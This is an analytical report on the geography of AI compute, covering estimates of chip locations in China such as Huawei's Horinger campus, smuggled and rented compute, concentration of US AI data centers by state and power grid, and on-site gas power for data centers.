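A government can base its legal claim to a data center on the site's location (the territorial principle) or on the operator's home country (the nationality principle). Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws that can require their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

The two measures can differ widely at individual sites. The details below come from the September and November 2026 versions of Epoch AI's data.

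| Site | Location | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, under construction | UAE | G42, Emirati (likely) | OpenAI |
| Core42 Lake Mariner | New York State | Core42, Emirati | G42 (likely) |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | Oracle, American (likely) | Not listed |
| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | CoreWeave, American | OpenAI (speculative) |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | Not listed | Not listed |

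G42's subsidiary Core42 had about 72,000 H100e in New York State, while G42's better-known campus in Abu Dhabi was still unfinished. The New York figure is uncertain because drone footage in May showed no moving fans at one of the two buildings. Those chips count toward the United States if compute is mapped by location, but toward the UAE if it is mapped by ownership. The Emirati fund MGX has also invested in both Stargate and a planned 1 GW data center in France, according to Latitude Media, but a financial stake doesn't necessarily give an investor any say over who uses the chips.

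Mapping compute by territory is useful because data centers are physical objects that local police can search, a local court can order shut, and a government can seize. A grid failure takes a data center offline no matter who owns it. Location also determines who could attack it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

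Ownership and use are worth mapping because a host country may have little say over what its data centers do. The company that owns the chips decides who can rent them, and the user decides which models to train. Nationality also matters for export rules, because a government that licenses chip sales can set conditions for the buyer as well as the destination. Richardson and colleagues suggest that governments could have operators keep records of computing use, check what AI companies say about it, and enforce rules on chips already abroad. Export controls, by contrast, mostly apply before the chips are delivered.

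The two views differ most on sovereignty. India's data center policy and the European Commission's AI plans both treat domestic data centers as a way to protect national interests. Domestic data centers protect against a foreign court seizing the building or a cut in the connection to another continent. They protect less well against a foreign government giving orders to the operator. A British agency worried about American legal demands would gain little by moving its work from a Google site in Ohio to Google's site in Waltham Cross, England.

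The host country, the operator's home country and the country whose citizens' data is on the servers may all claim legal authority over one site, but a legal claim doesn't guarantee control. Which country prevails depends on its power to enforce its claim, agreements between the countries and whether the company cooperates. If an American operator in Norway received conflicting orders from the two governments, Norway could send police to the building, while the United States could penalize the company at home.

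The largest gap in the ownership data is in Johor, Malaysia. The two DayOne campuses there have 58% of the 1.5 GW at foreign sites in the sample of 31, and neither has a listed chip owner. Knowing their location is enough to study the load on Malaysia's grid, but not to work out which companies have access to the chips or which foreign government could give orders to the chips' owner.

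## How much AI compute can be located in China?

Researchers have tied only about 10 to 15% of China's AI compute to particular buildings, compared with 46% of the world's. They have good evidence for a few large campuses, sales estimates for most of the chips, and government totals that don't list individual sites. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the most detailed public analysis of any Chinese site.

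### Huawei's Horinger campus

The campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-story buildings but different rooftops. In a satellite image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the building next to it had no visible cooling equipment. Buildings in the South zone had far more cooling equipment. The North zone's cooling looked too sparse for AI servers, so Cottier left the zone out of the estimate. The equipment there had not changed for at least six months, so installation probably wasn't still under way.

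That left two buildings in the South zone and two in the West. Cottier estimated from their cooling equipment that they could support 286 MW of IT power.

Several signs suggest that three of the four buildings are running. They look finished, with generators and parking lots in place. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have colored "ghosts", which can appear when blades are moving because a satellite can record each color at a slightly different moment. The fourth has shown no such signs. A local government notice said it passed a completion step around September 23, and Epoch AI allows three more months for installing the servers.

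The timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on November 6, 2026, gives running totals. Subtracting each total from the next shows what each building adds.

| Building | Zone | Start of operation | IT power added | AI compute added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
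| 2 | West | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |
| 6 | South | February 2028 (projection) | 135 MW | 37,000 H100e |

Epoch AI reduces the total for the first four buildings from 286 MW to 216 MW because it assumes that some of the racks are empty. It multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger development area, but Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier than that average. Cottier compares 242 MW with the power of Colossus 2. That figure is higher than the 170 MW now listed as operating and closer to the running buildings' capacity before the occupancy adjustment, about 224 MW.

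### From power to chips

Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, so Epoch AI assumes they are Huawei's Ascend models. It inferred which models were available from estimates of Huawei's sales over time, allowing four months between sale and installation. This gave a mix of 910C and older 910B chips in the first building and only 910Cs in the others. On these assumptions, the three running buildings would hold about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B.

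Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, and each 910B as about 0.34:

105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.34 ≈ 82,500 H100e

Cottier estimates 81,000, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The interval is wide because errors in cooling capacity, rack occupancy and chip type all affect the result.

The estimate works out to about 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. A GPU at Stargate Abilene uses about 2 kW but performs more than three times as many operations.

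Building 6 would have even less compute per megawatt than the existing buildings. It can reportedly hold 100,000 chips, which Epoch AI expects to be Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT. That chip performs about half as many 8-bit operations as an H100, and fewer than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei made the 950's dies smaller to get more working chips from its Chinese manufacturer. Applying the same 76% factor leaves 76,000 chips. At about half an H100e each, they come to 38,000 H100e, close to the projected 37,000.

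### The comparison with Colossus 2

In mid-November, Cottier put Horinger at 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. By November 30, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers the ratio to 5.5% even though nothing had changed at Horinger. The increase at Colossus 2 was about four times Horinger's total compute.

If Building 2 opens in late December as expected, Horinger will have 104,000 H100e, which will again be 7% of Colossus 2's capacity if Colossus 2 hasn't grown further. A ratio like this needs a date for both sites and a wide margin of error, since the uncertainty interval for Horinger alone allows anything from 2% to 10%.

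### Where the other Huawei chips could be

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. With the four-month delay, those are the chips that could have been running by August, and Horinger held about 11% of them. This share depends on a disputed sales figure. If Huawei sold 300,000 of these chips in 2025, as Bloomberg reported, instead of Epoch AI's 600,000, Horinger's share would be about 17%.

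Huawei's Wuhu site, in eastern China, accounts for some of the rest. Cottier names two Chinese sites as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, Wuhu and one in Ulanqab run by the data center company VNET. But Epoch AI's database now lists Wuhu at 53,000 H100e, well below Horinger, even though Wuhu's 197 MW is more than Horinger has running. If every chip at Wuhu were a 910C, which Epoch AI doesn't believe, the site would hold only about 70,000 of them, leaving more than 80% of the 910Cs sold by March somewhere else.

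Most of China's AI chips are probably spread over smaller sites. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each by the end of June, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Together they must hold at least 520,000 chips, from all manufacturers. At Horinger's 1.5 kW per chip, a site with 10,000 chips needs only 15 MW. Epoch AI has trouble identifying sites below 100 MW, so it could easily miss dozens of these sites.

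Companies occasionally disclose a cluster without saying where it is. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, the chips must be in one or more large data centers, but they could come from Huawei or another Chinese company. Some of Huawei's 910C chips may also still be in warehouses.

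### Ulanqab and the western hubs

In 2022, the Chinese government launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a program to move energy-intensive computing from the crowded east to regions with cheaper electricity. Ulanqab, a city about 350 km northwest of Beijing, belongs to one of the program's eight hubs. Companies there can cool their servers with outside air for almost ten months a year, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). Signals from Ulanqab reach Beijing in less than 5 milliseconds.

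The program helps researchers decide where to look, and Cottier's search for large sites focused on the major hubs. But companies and local governments have also built elsewhere. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute that counted more than 250 AI data centers, built or announced by mid-2024, across all regions of the country.

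Local authorities publish unusually useful figures for Ulanqab. Zhang (2026), in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*, reports that companies have signed 109 computing projects in the city's high-tech zone, that 22 are under construction, and that 460,000 of 720,000 server racks are in operation. People's Daily Online reports that the computing industry used 4.3 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of about 490 MW, and is expected to use 9 TWh in 2026, an average of about 1,030 MW.

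Dividing 1,030 MW among 460,000 racks gives only 2.2 kW per rack, whereas a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs uses more than 100 kW. The authorities are probably counting a standard unit of capacity instead of physical cabinets, so the rack count is a poor guide to the number of AI servers.

The electricity figures also help test company announcements. The energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab on August 6, 2026, with a planned capacity of 2 GW and room for a million GPUs, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Running at 2 GW from that day, the campus would use about 7 TWh by the end of the year. That would leave 2 TWh for the city's other data centers, which used more than twice as much in 2025. Unless the city's figure leaves out power from Envision's own wind farms, most of the 2 GW can't be running yet.

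DeepSeek reportedly plans to add 1 GW of data center capacity in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and start running part of it in late 2027 or early 2028. A site of that size would be far larger than any that a Chinese company now operates, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Zhipu AI is also building a 1 GW project, using only domestic chips, according to the same article. DeepSeek has not confirmed its plan, and whether it has signed a chip contract is undisclosed, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. However, the company has advertised for a data center engineer to work in Ulanqab.

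A gigawatt may also provide less compute than expected. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is about half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, but they would provide only 80,000 H100e, about the same as Horinger has now. They would need about 280 MW at the power per chip projected for Horinger's Building 6. Either the reported order covers only a first phase or DeepSeek will need many more chips.

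### What the official totals count

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regularly reports the country's "intelligent computing capacity", its term for computing capacity suited to AI. The total was 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10^18 calculations per second.

The total is hard to convert to H100e because the announcement doesn't say which number format it uses. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives the June 2025 total as 788 EFLOPS in 16-bit operations. The ministry reported growth of 177% over the following year, which leads from 788 to almost exactly 2,185, so the newer figure is probably in 16-bit too. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second in that format, half its 8-bit speed:

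2,185 × 10^18 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 2.2 million H100e

If the ministry adds up data-sheet figures that assume sparsity, the total is only 1.1 million. Local statistics have the same problem. Inner Mongolia reported 363 EFLOPS in August 2026. Horinger would make up 22% of that if the region counts 16-bit operations and 44% if it counts 8-bit operations.

Official targets are also inconsistent. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the 2025 goal of Eastern Data, Western Compute as 300 EFLOPS in 32-bit operations for all computing in the country. Strider and SCSP give a 2025 goal of 105 EFLOPS for AI compute, but the ministry's total was already more than seven times that by June 2025.

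Independent researchers instead estimate China's compute by counting chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026, adds up legal imports (460,000 H100e), smuggled chips (452,000) and chips from Chinese companies (904,000). Epoch AI's figures for the same three sources imply a similar total.

| Estimate | Date | Compute in China |
|---|---|---|
| Official total, if in 16-bit operations | End of 2025 | 1.6 million H100e |
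| Official total, if in 16-bit operations | June 2026 | 2.2 million H100e |
| ChinaTalk, without compute rented abroad | Early 2026 | 1.8 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | about 1.9 million H100e |

These totals agree surprisingly well and put China's share at 8 to 10% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

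The growth of the official total is harder to explain. It doubled from 788 EFLOPS in mid-2025 to 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of the year, a figure given in an official speech. IDC had projected 1,037. The increase equals about 810,000 H100e in six months, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold 530,000 in all of 2025. Smuggled chips and other Chinese brands could account for much of the difference. The ministry may also have started counting facilities it had missed before. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the ministry announced it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide.

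The ministry presumably has records for individual facilities, but the published figures don't show where any of the chips are. Outsiders have located four sites. Two of them, Horinger and Wuhu, together hold about 134,000 H100e. If VNET's Ulanqab site holds as much as Horinger, and the Zhangbei site in Epoch AI's database holds no more than Horinger, the four sites hold between 215,000 and 300,000 H100e, or 10 to 14% of the 2.2 million total.

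### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but some reach the country anyway through buyers elsewhere, so sales records place them in the wrong country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI compute but a third of China's. Epoch AI added these chips to its ownership data only in April 2026.

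Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which cover almost 300,000 H100e of chips that left legitimate supply chains. It assumes that only about a quarter of such cases become public, and allows for allegations that are false or overstated. The second starts from reports on sellers in China and the volumes they handle. The two medians were 530,000 and 700,000 H100e.

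Two other groups have published estimates. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure to H100e, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

| Smuggled compute, H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Total for both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
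| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. They are also sensitive to news. A single US criminal case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies trade records, says its own count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low, because it covers only six months and includes only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

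None of this shows which buildings the chips are in. In 2025, Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the western deserts, according to Quartz. That averages roughly 3,200 chips per site, too few to stand out in a satellite image. The plans also don't prove that the chips arrived. Nvidia's chief executive has said there is no evidence that any chips have been diverted, but a senior US Commerce Department official contradicted him.

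### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies also use a large amount of compute outside China. For example, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips, about 37,500 H100e, count toward the country where the provider installed them when mapping physical location, but would count as Chinese when comparing the compute available to Chinese and American companies.

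ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million H100e of compute abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than any of the three sources of chips inside China. Much of this compute is in Southeast Asia, and the largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The estimate also includes a multiplier for undiscovered deals. ChinaTalk's headline figure of 2.8 million H100e adds these rentals to the compute inside China, so it overstates the amount located in the country by about 50%.

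ChinaTalk published a separate estimate based on how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models. It also came to about 2.8 million H100e, but its author calls it less precise and says the match could be a coincidence. The actual amount of rented compute is unknown, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), and cloud providers don't publish figures for it.

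Renting compute remotely was generally legal when these researchers made their estimates. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, says the rule brings limits on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

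The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100's is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so the threshold is roughly 760 H100e, or about 300 B200s. Tencent's deal is about 50 times that size. Data centers that share their work over a network count together, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between them. Providers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or risk being cut off from future exports.

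The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that meet certain conditions. If Chinese customers lose access, the existing chips will probably stay in the same buildings and other customers will use them. A map of where chips are located would hardly change, but estimates of how much compute Chinese companies can use would quickly be out of date.

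### Testing a forecast of 2.5 GW

Xie and colleagues' inventory, which is based on company disclosures, puts China's AI capacity at 2.5 GW in 2030. China may already have passed that. At Horinger's density of about 480 H100e per megawatt, the compute in the official total for June 2026 would need 4.6 GW of IT power. At Colossus 2's density of about 1,180 per megawatt, it would need only 1.9 GW, but most of China's chips are much less efficient than that.

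Huawei's production supports the same conclusion. At 1.5 kW each, the 907,000 910Cs sold by March 2026 need about 1.4 GW. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips during 2026, which would need 2.3 GW at the same power per chip, though both figures include the first quarter of 2026. Huawei's chips alone could therefore need more than 2.5 GW once customers install them, long before 2030.

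Announced projects also exceed the forecast. Envision's campus and the DeepSeek and Zhipu projects total 4 GW, though some capacity may be counted twice if one company rents space from another. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, has contracted more than 7 GW of AI data centers. The government's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, or about 9.9 million H100e at 16-bit precision. Fitting that into 2.5 GW would take more than three times the compute per megawatt of Colossus 2.

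The 2.5 GW is better understood as the part of China's AI capacity that public records reveal, because the inventory counts no capacity for sites that can't be classified. Federal Reserve staff (2026) handled the same lack of information differently, treating the recorded Chinese systems as a lower bound and leaving China out of their chart of planned clusters through 2030.

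## How concentrated is AI compute by region and power grid?

US public records are much fuller than China's, and detailed enough to compare individual states. Texas ranks first in both main sources. But power grids don't follow state borders, and the PJM grid in the East and Midwest has at least as many large AI sites as Texas.

### The leading states

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Those five states have 37 of the 99 sites, but only two of the five largest, Stargate Abilene and Meta's Prometheus. A site count treats a 17 MW cluster in an Atlanta building, listed by Globaia, the same as Colossus 2. It also includes unfinished sites, which made up 20 of the 96 in the mid-November version, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026).

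Xie and colleagues estimate that in 2024 Texas had 1.9 GW of capacity, Virginia 1.8 GW and Tennessee 1.1 GW, or 21%, 20% and 12% of the US total. Texas used a smaller share of the electricity, about 15%, probably because many of its sites were new and still filling up.

If companies build what they have disclosed, Texas will have 12.1 GW of AI capacity in 2030, or 34% of the US total. Louisiana follows with 3.8 GW, Pennsylvania with 3.6 GW and Virginia with 3.0 GW. This ranking depends heavily on four campuses, two in Texas and one each in Louisiana and Pennsylvania, which make up 10.1 GW of the 35.3 GW national total. Louisiana had almost no AI capacity in 2024, so a long delay to Meta's Hyperion campus could take the state out of second place.

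### Why Virginia leads in data centers but not in AI

Virginia has the most data centers of all kinds of any US state. Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers* reports 398 operating in Virginia, 296 in Texas, 277 in California and 166 in Ohio, based on a commercial directory's listings from February 2026. Ohio has fewer than half as many as Virginia, but the two tie in Epoch AI's database, where California isn't among the top five states. Virginia also leads in capacity, with 24% of the US total against 15% for Texas, according to data from the research firm DC Byte in TechRepublic's *Why Texas is Dominating as a Site for AI Factories*.

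Most of that capacity is used for things other than AI. AI accounts for only 15 to 25% of the electricity that data centers use, according to Energy Central, a power industry website. Northern Virginia grew as a hub for internet traffic and cloud services, which benefit from being close to users and other networks. Training an AI model depends much less on proximity, and TechRepublic describes available power as now the main factor in choosing a site.

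AI also seems to make up a larger share of data center capacity in Texas than in Virginia. Virginia's 2024 AI capacity in Xie and colleagues' inventory equals about 22% of the 8.3 GW of data centers that the property firm JLL counted there a year later. For Texas, the share is about 42% of 4.5 GW. These percentages are rough because the two sources use different dates and definitions.

Virginia may not have been behind in AI in 2024, since a gap of 0.1 GW is well within the inventory's uncertainty. The inventory probably raises Virginia's standing by including mixed-use buildings, while Epoch AI probably lowers it by leaving out most buildings that opened before 2024.

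The two states differ more in the data centers still to be built. Pew lists 287 planned data centers in Virginia and 170 in Texas, but DC Byte finds that Texas leads in capacity both under construction and planned. The Texas projects must therefore be much larger on average.

### A state is not a grid

A grid region is an area in which one organization continuously balances electricity supply and demand. Its borders follow utility territories. Google has AI data centers in Omaha, Nebraska, and across the Missouri River in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Omaha's utility belongs to the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, but the utility in Council Bluffs belongs to MISO, whose territory runs from the upper Midwest to Louisiana. Most of Indiana is also in MISO, but Amazon's New Carlisle campus is in a part of the state that belongs to PJM.

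Texas is also split between power grids. Fermi America plans to build its Project Matador campus near Amarillo, where the local utility belongs to the Southwest Power Pool. Some of the 12.1 GW expected in Texas would therefore not add to demand on the ERCOT grid, even if every campus bought all its power from a utility.

PJM covers almost all of Ohio and Virginia, which gives it 14 sites in Epoch AI's database. New Carlisle and a site in New Jersey bring the total to at least 16, one more than Texas has.

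Epoch AI's database has no field for grid region, and in mid-November it listed a power company for only 19 of 96 sites, so researchers have to infer the region from each site's location. The table shows the inferred regions for the five largest sites in late November and for DayOne Nusajaya, the largest site outside the United States, whose figure is from November 18.

| Site | State | Grid region | IT power |
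|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | Tennessee Valley Authority | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | PJM | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | ERCOT | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Ohio | PJM | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Southern Company | 636 MW |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Johor | Peninsular Malaysia | 473 MW |

The Tennessee Valley Authority is a federally owned utility that serves Tennessee and parts of neighboring states. Southern Company is a group of utilities in the Southeast.

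### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the share of the largest place. A second is the combined share of the largest few. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which economists developed to study markets, uses every place's share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one place's share of the total, written as a fraction. If three places have 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. It equals 1 when everything is in one place and 1/n when n places have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of places with equal shares that would produce the same index, which is about 2.6 in this example.

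The next table applies all three measures to the six sites, which total 4,892 MW. It also adds a wider boundary, the interconnection, which is a large area of synchronized power systems. PJM, MISO, the Tennessee Valley Authority and Southern Company are in the Eastern Interconnection, while ERCOT is its own interconnection. Peninsular Malaysia counts as a separate grid in both grid rows.

| Boundary | Largest place | Its share | Share of the largest three | HHI | Equal places |
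|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Colossus 2 | 25% | 64% | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| State | Tennessee | 25% | 64% | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| Grid region | PJM | 35% | 77% | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| Interconnection | Eastern | 73% | 100% | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Country | United States | 90% | 100% | 0.83 | 1.2 |

The same megawatts look fairly spread out when grouped by site and extremely concentrated when grouped by country. This is partly because merging two places with shares a and b replaces a² + b² in the concentration index with (a + b)², which is larger by 2ab, so wider boundaries can only raise the index. A concentration figure therefore means little without the boundary used to calculate it.

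Each grid's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Among the five US sites, PJM has 39% of the IT power and the Tennessee Valley Authority has 28%. In H100e, PJM's share falls to 33% and the Tennessee Valley Authority's rises to 30%, because New Carlisle's Trainium chips provide less compute per megawatt than the chips at Colossus 2.

Yet another grid, MISO, leads in planned capacity among the five largest sites. These sites total 9.1 GW in Epoch AI's November 6 ranking by expected final size. Two of them, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin and Meta's Hyperion, are in MISO and account for 43% of that capacity. New Carlisle, the only one in PJM, accounts for 21%.

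The six sites are a small sample, with 31% of the database's IT power. For the whole database, we can set limits on the site-level index from the total IT power and the five largest sites, which contribute 0.017. The other 94 sites add the least if they are all the same size, and the most if as many as possible are as big as Fairwater Atlanta. The index is therefore between 0.022 and 0.046, which means the database is as concentrated as 22 to 45 sites of equal size would be.

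Applying the same method to US states in Xie and colleagues' inventory gives an index between 0.10 and 0.15 for 2024 and between 0.15 and 0.18 for 2030. Texas accounts for most of the increase. Its share rises 13 percentage points, while the combined share of the three largest states rises only from 52% to 55%.

### What a shared grid region means for failures

Sites in the same grid region depend on the same operator and the same pool of reserve power. During a severe heat wave or cold spell, the operator may run short of power and order power cuts across the region. The sites also follow the same operator's rules, so when ERCOT stopped approving new large data centers during the Texas audit, the pause affected projects hundreds of kilometers apart.

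Data centers can also cause problems for each other when a voltage dip makes many of them disconnect at once. Particle.news' *AI Growth Forces Data Centers to Build On‑Site Gas Plants* lists a July 2024 voltage event in northern Virginia and a rare Level 3 alert from NERC, the reliability standards body, in May 2026.

Most power cuts are local. A storm or equipment failure usually affects one town or campus. New Carlisle and Prometheus are both on the PJM grid but about 350 km apart, so a local fault at one would not normally reach the other. Backup generators and batteries can also keep a site running through a cut.

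Sites in different grid regions can still fail together. One winter storm can cover several regions, and gas plants in different regions may rely on the same fuel supply. A software fault at a cloud company can take down sites on separate continents.

Equally concentrated compute can carry different outage risks. Suppose two equal sites are each offline 1% of the time. Both are offline at once 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent, but 1% of the time if the same events always cause both failures. The HHI is 0.5 in either case. PJM's 35% share of compute at the six sites therefore shows only how much compute one operator's shortages and rules could affect, not how much a single failure would take offline.

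### The Power Stress Index

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* tries to measure what data centers do to a region's power supply. Its forecast of where six large companies will build feeds into a Power Stress Index (PSI):

PSI = annual electricity demand of data centers in the region ÷ annual electricity supply in the region

Demand covers all computing by the six companies, not only AI. Supply is each region's 2024 generation, extended to 2030 at the average growth rate from 2019 to 2024. A region that generated 100 TWh in 2019 and 110 TWh in 2024 would reach about 123 TWh in 2030. If its data centers used 30 TWh, its PSI would be 0.24.

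Ireland has the highest figure for 2030, at nearly 0.5. Oregon is above 0.25, and Texas, Japan and Australia are below 0.10. Virginia's figure is less clear because the abstract puts it above 0.25, while the results give a range of 0.20 to 0.30 for Virginia, Nebraska and Washington.

The labels aren't consistent either. The results section sets the threshold for high stress at 0.25, but in the methods section 0.25 is labeled moderate and high stress starts at 0.40. Ireland is highly stressed under both definitions, but Oregon may be highly stressed only under the 0.25 threshold.

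Dividing demand by supply is a reasonable way to find regions where data centers are large compared with the power system. It is a poor measure of stress, partly because it ignores everyone else's demand. Consider two regions that each generate 100 TWh a year:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Data center demand | 25 TWh | 8 TWh |
| All other demand | 60 TWh | 95 TWh |
| Generation left over | 15 TWh | −3 TWh |
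| PSI | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The index rates Region A as three times as stressed, although Region B is the one that runs short.

Annual totals also hide the hours when power is scarcest, since a grid with plenty of energy across the year can still run short on a freezing evening. The paper describes its denominator as generation capacity, but the formula uses the energy generated over a whole year.

Another problem is that a state's PSI can differ greatly from that of its grid region. For example, a state that generates 100 TWh and has 25 TWh of data center demand has a PSI of 0.25. If its grid region generates 800 TWh and has 60 TWh of data center demand, the region's PSI is only 0.075. Neither figure accounts for whether the lines into the state can carry the extra power. This matters for Virginia, which can draw on power plants throughout PJM as long as the transmission lines have room.

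### Texas and Ireland as tests

According to the paper, Texas can absorb AI demand relatively easily because it has an efficient process for connecting new customers, a large and varied power supply, and competitive prices.

In June 2025, the Texas Tribune's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* (2025) reported that developers faced waits of several years for a grid connection, which were leading many to build their own power supply. Since then, connection requests have grown to more than five times the grid's record demand, and the state has paused approvals for large data centers. ERCOT's new process of studying projects in batches has not yet proved helpful, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026).

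None of this proves that Texas is short of electricity. Its problem so far has been connecting customers quickly, which depends on studies, substations and power lines that the PSI doesn't include. Xie and colleagues expect AI data centers in Texas to use 50.8 TWh in 2030, almost nine times as much as in 2024. Even then, the PSI would stay low, at no more than about 0.10, because Texas power plants generate more than 500 TWh a year.

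The index fits Ireland better because Ireland is an island with limited links to other grids, so its data centers can't draw on a huge neighboring system as Virginia's can. The grid operator has largely stopped new connections around Dublin, as a high index would suggest. Ireland also requires new data centers to match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy, according to BloombergNEF. But Ireland's score covers data centers of every kind. It is good evidence that cloud computing is concentrated in and around Dublin, though it doesn't show how much AI compute is there.

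### When a data center brings its own power

Behind-the-meter power comes from generators on or beside a site that supply it directly instead of through the public grid. With this kind of supply, the demand that the grid has to meet is:

Grid demand = facility power in use − on-site generation

At full load, Stargate Abilene's eight buildings need about 1,154 MW of facility power. The campus would take all of that from the grid with its gas turbines off, but only about 794 MW if the 360 MW of turbines in its permit documents ran at full output. A map of sites doesn't show this difference. Generators can also be in a different state from the data center, as Colossus 2's turbines in Mississippi are.

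Gas plants have become a common way to avoid grid connection delays. At least three of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate program will use them, according to Epoch AI. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that on-site gas will supply about 2.5 GW, or a quarter, of the power for the data centers Anthropic has contracted. In February 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* found 46 US data centers with plans for behind-the-meter power. Their combined capacity was 56 GW, about 30% of all planned US data center capacity. By July, there were 59 such data centers with about 90 GW, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

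### How much gas power is planned

In October 2026, Better Data Center Project and the environmental law group Earthjustice counted 177 GW of planned gas capacity for data centers. BloombergNEF counted 181 GW worldwide, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* found 74 plants totaling 143 GW, and Argus Media's *Texas leads US push to power data centers with gas* (2026) reports that 32 of them are in Texas.

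These counts overlap. Better Data Center Project's *Where is “Bring Your Own Power” being built?* (2026) lists data from the Environmental Integrity Project and Cleanview among its sources. The agreement between the counts suggests that researchers are finding most of the announcements, but it is weak evidence of how many plants developers will build.

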